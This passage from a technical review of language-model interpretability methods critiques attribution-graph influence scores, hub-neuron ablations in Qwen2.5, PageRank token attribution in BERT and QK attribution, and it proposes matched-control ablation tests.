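Indirect effects are also harder to predict. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Switching features off often didn't change the model's prediction, so in many experiments they set features to negative multiples of their original activation. In the acronym example, a feature that promotes words with "A" as the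 second letter had only a minor effect at −1 times its activation and a clear effect at −5 times. The stronger intervention shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it contributed on the original prompt.

*DifFRACT* repeats the test on pairs of features in the image model FLUX.1 [schnell]. It takes the top 30 features in each graph and compares predicted influence with real ablation effects for all 870 ordered pairs. This is useful for evaluating rankings because it shows whether the score can distinguish between features near the top of the list.

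However, the graph has no loops, so at most one feature in each pair can influence the other. At least 435 of the 870 ordered pairs therefore have a predicted influence of zero, and their real effect within a single run is also zero. If the calculation includes exactly 435 such pairs, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.86 even if the predictions for the other 435 were random. The correlation should include only pairs in which the source comes before the target.

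*DifFRACT* measures the absolute change in the target's input, while the influence score is based on shares, so the two measures can rank the same effects in opposite orders even if the graph is accurate.

### Removing hub neurons

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) build a graph from the hidden state at one layer of a model. Each node, which they call a neuron, is one number in the hidden state, and each edge is the correlation between two neurons' values over the tokens of a text. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested, has 896 neurons per layer.

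They averaged the graphs over many texts and selected the 50 neurons with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every individual text, whereas a randomly chosen neuron would be among the top 50 only 5.6% of the time. They then set the top 1% of neurons by degree to zero in a middle layer and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell by 45.4% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and by 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8% in the larger ones, up to 14 billion parameters. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the neurons with the highest activation lowered accuracy by at least 20%, but always by less than removing the hubs.

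These drops appear to be relative to the original accuracy. In another experiment, the model with 1.5 billion parameters kept just over 51% accuracy after a drop of 11.73%, which puts its original accuracy at about 58%. A drop of 57.5% would then leave about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. If all five models fell to guessing, the drops would be larger for larger models only because those models started with higher scores. We also can't tell which abilities depended on the hubs from the score of a model that guesses on every question.

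The damage may have little to do with the hubs' correlations. Language models often have a few outlier neurons with values far larger than the rest, and some of them spike at the first token of a text. Suppose two neurons vary independently over 256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1, but both jump to 100 at the first token. That one token would raise their correlation to about 0.97. Since every text has a first token, the same neurons would be hubs in every text. Zheng and colleagues' formula includes the first token, but whether such spikes produced their hubs is untested.

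Setting an outlier neuron to zero also affects all the other neurons, because Qwen models divide the hidden state by its overall size before the next step. If 895 neurons have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, removing the large one makes all the others about 3.5 times as large after this division. The later layers then receive input unlike anything in training. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that if performance drops after a unit is set to zero, we can't tell whether the unit was important or the model just failed on unfamiliar activity. Replacing the value with its average is less harmful, and using a value from another example avoids the problem.

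The comparison with highly active neurons only partly answers this objection. Removing hubs did more damage than removing highly active neurons, so activation as Zheng and colleagues measured it doesn't fully explain the damage. But the two groups may overlap, and a ranking by average activation could miss neurons whose activations are large only at the first token.

A better control would pair each hub with a low-degree neuron in the same layer whose values have a similar average, variance and maximum size. Researchers would replace the values of each neuron in the pair separately with values from another text and measure the change in the output probabilities. If the hubs still had much larger effects, their connections would provide information that the size of their values does not. The most extreme outliers may have no low-degree match, in which case the test would have to leave them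 out.

Zheng and colleagues also removed neurons from the bottom of the ranking. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the 10% with the lowest degree reduced accuracy by 2.86%, and removing 25% reduced it by 11.73%. An established pruning method based on activations did much worse, leaving accuracy at 30% after removing 25% of neurons. But there was no comparison with removing random neurons at these levels, so the low-degree neurons may be no more dispensable than average. Smaller changes to individual neurons can reveal more specific functions. Without using degree, Zheng and colleagues set neurons to different fixed values and found one that changed answers to science and technology questions 3.57 times as often as answers to social science questions.

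### PageRank on input tokens

Removing tokens from the input avoids editing the model's internal activity. In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) use PageRank to estimate which tokens matter most to a text classifier. They study encoder models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other.

The graph has one node for each token at each level of the model, including the input. A 100-token text in a 12-layer model therefore has 1,300 nodes. In the best version of the method, the edge between two tokens in neighbouring levels has the weight

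$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \max\left(0,\; A \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}\right),$$

where $A$ is the attention weight and $y$ is the classifier's output. An edge is strong if the model attends to the token and more attention would raise the output. Azarkhalili and colleagues normalize the weights and compute PageRank with the usual damping factor of 0.85.

To test the scores, they mask the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each level they measure how much the probability of the predicted label falls, then average the nine results. A larger average fall means the method is better at finding important tokens. They compare PageRank with 13 other methods on five data sets.

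| Data set | Raw attention | PageRank on attention | Attention × gradient without PageRank | PageRank on attention × gradient | Best of the 13 other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews) | 0.348 | 0.372 | 0.367 | 0.412 | 0.405 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.361 | 0.337 | 0.380 | 0.371 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.394 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.443 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.419 | 0.443 | 0.434 |
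| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.402 | 0.396 |

PageRank with gradients was best on four of the five data sets, by statistically significant margins of 0.006 to 0.009. It was also best on these four when Azarkhalili and colleagues masked the lowest-scoring tokens, where a smaller fall in probability is better. On IMDB, masking these tokens lowered the probability by 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the next best method. Its lead was larger on longer texts. In a separate test on IMDB reviews, its advantage over AttCAT, a strong competitor, was 0.011 on the shortest quarter of the length range and 0.031 on the full range. On another measure, based on the logarithm of the probability, AttCAT was slightly ahead on the shorter texts.

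The test is fairer than the hub-neuron experiment because every method removes the same number of tokens in the same way. But five of the nine levels mask at least half the text, and a mostly masked review is also unlike normal input. Masking only 10% or 20% of the tokens would reduce this problem.

It is less clear how much PageRank itself contributes. The closest comparison in the table is attention times gradient without PageRank, which scored 0.014 to 0.054 lower. That method may also combine layers differently, so the gap may not be due to PageRank.

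A simpler score on the same graph would be a better comparison. Azarkhalili and colleagues describe a random walker that moves on to the next layer, but their published algorithm adds every edge in both directions with the same weight. On such a graph, as on a co-occurrence graph, a token's PageRank may depend largely on its strength, the total weight of its edges. Ranking tokens by strength would show whether PageRank adds anything.

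The method doesn't yet work for models like GPT, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Azarkhalili and colleagues expect importance to accumulate on late tokens. If edges ran in both directions, early tokens could gain importance instead, because more tokens can attend to them. Either way, the ranking would partly reflect position.

### Why low-scoring features can matter

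Because standard attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, a feature that acts mainly by steering attention can have a low influence score.

Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, which become attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The first token contributes 4 times its weight to the correct answer, and the second subtracts 4 times its weight, for a total of about 3.05. If one feature supplies the whole score of 2, removing it makes the two weights equal, and the total falls to zero. A graph built with frozen attention has no edge for this effect. An ablation that also freezes attention would miss the effect too and seem to confirm the feature's low centrality score, even though both measurements understate the feature's importance.

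Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method called QK attribution to recover these effects. An attention score depends on the token that attends (the query) and the token it may attend to (the key). Writing both hidden states as sums of features gives

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j,$$

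where $i$ runs over the features at the query, $j$ over those at the key, $a$ is a feature's activation and $v$ its direction. The full formula also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier type of graph shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. Using QK attribution, they found that features for the name of an aunt or uncle helped draw attention to it. When they removed these features only from the attention calculation, in 3% to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

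They found a similar mechanism in the question about the year World War II ended. Features that mark an option as correct draw attention to it. Weakening these features on the right option and strengthening them on a wrong one produced results that supported this explanation.

These effects are hard to add to a centrality score because a QK term depends on two source features at once, while an ordinary edge joins one source to one target. If either feature is missing, the term is zero. A centrality score could give both features full credit, which counts the effect twice, or divide the credit between them, which understates the effect of removing either one. QK attribution also explains attention scores before the softmax normalizes them across tokens. A feature on another token can therefore change the result by drawing attention to that token.

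### Why high-scoring features can be dispensable

A high-scoring feature may contribute a lot in the original run and still have little effect when removed, because other parts of the model compensate. Suppose a feature supplies 4 of a logit of 5 while keeping a backup feature inactive. When the first feature is removed, the backup activates and supplies 3. The logit falls only from 5 to 4, although the first feature had an influence of 0.8. The backup isn't in the original graph, because the graph includes only active features.

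Kamath and colleagues saw signs of such self-repair among attention heads. They had to change many heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally", and suspected that when one head stopped attending to the name, a later head started attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

Running each ablation twice can show how much compensation occurs. In the first run, the researcher holds all other features and the attention patterns at their original values, so that only the ablated feature's direct contribution to the output changes. In the second, the other features and attention patterns can respond. The effects in the example would be 4 and 1, so the backup restored 3. If a feature acts through other features, the first run would also block its indirect effects, so the difference measures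 compensation only for direct contributions. Removing the feature and its suspected backup together would provide further evidence.

Accuracy is a poor measure of redundancy because a model can stay accurate after losing features that contribute to its answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies features in GPT-2 that are selective for particular names, using prompts that the model should complete with the right name. Ablating one of the top ten features lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits when the feature preferred the correct name, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The model was still correct on 98% of prompts after 15 such features were removed together. The paper concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary.

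The result can be explained without a backup mechanism. The correct name's average lead was 3.71 logits, so losing 0.67 would still leave a lead of about 3. The features are also selective for particular names, so most of the 15 may be irrelevant to any one prompt. Removing several features for the same name, and measuring the lead instead of accuracy, would better test whether they can replace each other.

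### A test with matched controls

None of these experiments shows how much centrality adds to simpler information about the same nodes. Researchers could test this by comparing each central feature with a less central control. The control should come from the same prompt and layer, have a similar degree and activation size, and activate about as often in ordinary text. If degree is the score under test, researchers would match only on the other properties. They should also match token position where possible, since it limits the number of edges a feature can have.

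Both features in a pair need the same intervention. The main intervention would replace each feature's contribution with one from another prompt and let attention change in response. A second version would freeze attention to match the graph's assumptions. The outcome measure could be the KL divergence that Ameisen and colleagues used. If the within-pair difference in log effects has a standard deviation of 1, a study would need about 125 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 28% difference in typical effect size. Features from one prompt aren't independent, so the pairs should come from many prompts.

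If good matches are scarce, a regression can use all the features:

$$\log E = b_0 + b_1 \log a + b_2 \log f + b_3 \log d + b_\ell + b_c \log C.$$

Here $E$ is the ablation effect, $a$ the activation size, $f$ the frequency, $d$ the degree, $C$ the centrality score, and $b_\ell$ a separate constant for each layer. The researchers would fit the equation with and without the last term, then compare how well the two versions predict ablation effects on new prompts.

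Centrality can add much less to a prediction based on activation than its own correlation with the effect of ablation suggests. Suppose centrality correlates at 0.6 with that effect, activation correlates at 0.7 with it, and the two predictors correlate at 0.8 with each other. Activation alone then explains 49.0% of the variation in effects, and adding centrality raises this only to 49.4%.

Matching can even reverse a result. *Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations* (2026) compares classifiers that use graphs of a transformer's hidden states with simpler alternatives. The graph classifier reached an AUROC of 0.839 (0.5 is chance), and the model's confidence combined with text length reached 0.840. Among texts of exactly the same length, confidence alone did better than the graph classifier (0.817 against 0.806). In a separate comparison of individual node scores, degree reached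 0.670, strength 0.674, closeness 0.649 and betweenness 0.629, all below the 0.686 of a classifier that used the raw hidden states. These experiments tested prediction and involved no ablation, but the same baselines would suit an ablation study.

Much of the data for a matched test of the influence score may already exist, since Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and their graphs contain the features' layers, activations and edges. Researchers would need to add each feature's frequency and repeat the ablations without freezing attention. They should also report unmatched results, because activation and degree may partly explain why a feature matters.
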